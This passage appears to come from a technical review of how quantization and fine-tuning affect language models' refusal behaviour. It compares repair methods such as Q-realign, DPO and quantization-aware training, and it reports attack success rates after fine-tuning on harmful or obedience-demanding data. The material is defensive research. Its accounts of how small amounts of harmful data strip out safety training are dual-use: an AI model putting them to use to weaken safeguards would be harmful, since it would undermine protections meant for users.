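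Preference training can teach a model to refuse again whether rounding erased its safety update or disturbed other weights, so the success of retraining is weak evidence about why refusal fell. Much of the damage may have come from fine-tuning rather than rounding, because the three comparison methods train the model on other data while quantizing it. After training on ten harmful examples, even the unquantized Llama fulfilled 50.0% of harmful requests, compared with 85.3% for a 4-bit model trained with QLoRA, which adds a LoRA update to quantized weights. The paper gives no equivalent unquantized figure for training on harmless conversations.

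The repaired model's safety also depended heavily on the training data. At 4 bits, the attack success rate was 1.8% after training on harmless conversations, but about 14% after training on either directly harmful examples or examples that demanded absolute obedience. The tests of usefulness did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could not show whether the repair made the model too cautious.

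### Adding refusal through the quantizer

Quantization can also restore refusals that a model has lost. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repairs models whose refusals weakened during later fine-tuning. In each layer of the original chat model, it fits a linear boundary between activations for harmful and harmless requests. It then adjusts the quantizer's scaling and clipping so that activations for harmful requests fall clearly on the harmful side of this boundary, while those for harmless requests stay close to their previous values.

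Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 40.4% of test requests after fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. Quantizing the fine-tuned model to 8 bits with Q-realign cut this to 7.9%. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the rate fell from 44.2% to 8.7% at 8 bits and to 13.6% with 4-bit weights.

The calibration data mattered here too. In the 10% version, the 8-bit rate was 15.8% when half of the calibration requests were harmful, instead of the usual three quarters. When all of them were harmful, the model wrote incoherent text. An optimiser can arrange quantization errors to favour refusal, which supports the idea that their arrangement matters as well as their size. A quantized model can therefore refuse well without having kept its original safety update.

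### Fragile minima

The narrow range of weight values that *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* blames for the return of forgotten text is known as a sharp minimum, because the training loss rises steeply around it. For an error E, the change in the loss is approximately:

change in loss ≈ ⟨g, E⟩ + ½ EᵀHE

Here g is the gradient and H describes the curvature of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, g is zero, so only the second term remains. The remedy is to train the model until the behaviour holds over a wider range of weights.

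Preserving small weight changes during training should prevent erasure, but would not by itself help if the model is in a sharp minimum. In that case, random errors should do about as much damage as real rounding errors of the same size. Reversing the sign of every error should not change the damage either, because the two minus signs in EᵀHE cancel.

Yuan and Yuan's unlearning results favour erasure as the explanation. Preserving small weight changes during training prevented most of the recovery of unlearned knowledge, even though the later rounding errors were probably about as large as before. Stochastic rounding might also have helped by adding noise during training, which can lead to a flatter minimum, but this is less likely because a 32-bit master copy gave the same improvement.

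A sharp minimum does not explain Kaya's results for refusal well either, because the effect seemed to depend mostly on the sign of the errors. This suggests that the effect comes mostly from the first term of the formula, which can be large for refusal because a chat model's weights are not at a minimum for any particular set of jailbreaks. Flatter minima might still reduce the part of the shift that does not depend on the sign.

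### Training at the released precision

A developer can avoid the later rounding step by training the model in the format that users will run. In quantization-aware training, the program keeps a precise master copy of the weights but calculates the model's replies with rounded ones:

W ← W − η · ∇L(Q(W))

L is the training loss, η is the learning rate, and ∇L(Q(W)) is the gradient of the loss at the rounded weights. The program applies this gradient to the master copy as if there had been no rounding. Small changes can therefore build up until a weight crosses a rounding boundary, which guards against erasure. The loss includes the effects of rounding errors, so training can also correct the disturbance they cause.

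Quantization-aware training protects only the behaviour that the training covers. *Q-resafe* tested LLM-QAT, a version that fine-tunes all of a model's weights. After training on harmless conversations, the 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 16.9% of harmful requests and the 8-bit copy 15.1%, compared with 0.3% for the original. The small gap between the two copies suggests that the training did more harm than the rounding. DPO on the 4-bit copy then reduced its rate to 1.5%. The paper recommends building safety into quantization-aware training as a next step, instead of repairing models afterwards.

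Some developers now release open-weight models in 4 bits, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Moonshot with Kimi K2 Thinking. Users do not have to round these models again, but this protects refusal only if the developer trained and tested refusal with the same 4-bit weights. Rounding a finished 16-bit model before release would carry the same risk as rounding it afterwards. GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled almost none of the harmful prompts in Neuwinger and colleagues' main tests, so a model released in 4 bits can refuse very reliably. It has no 16-bit counterpart for comparison, so we cannot tell from this result how much the training format contributed.

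Anyone who fine-tunes such a release faces the problem in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The starting weights already lie on allowed 4-bit values. If someone converts them to 16 bits, adds refusal training and rounds them back with the same scales, every change smaller than half a step disappears. Typical changes are far smaller than that, so rounding would remove nearly the whole update, even if training kept a 32-bit master copy. Including the final rounding in the new training would avoid this.
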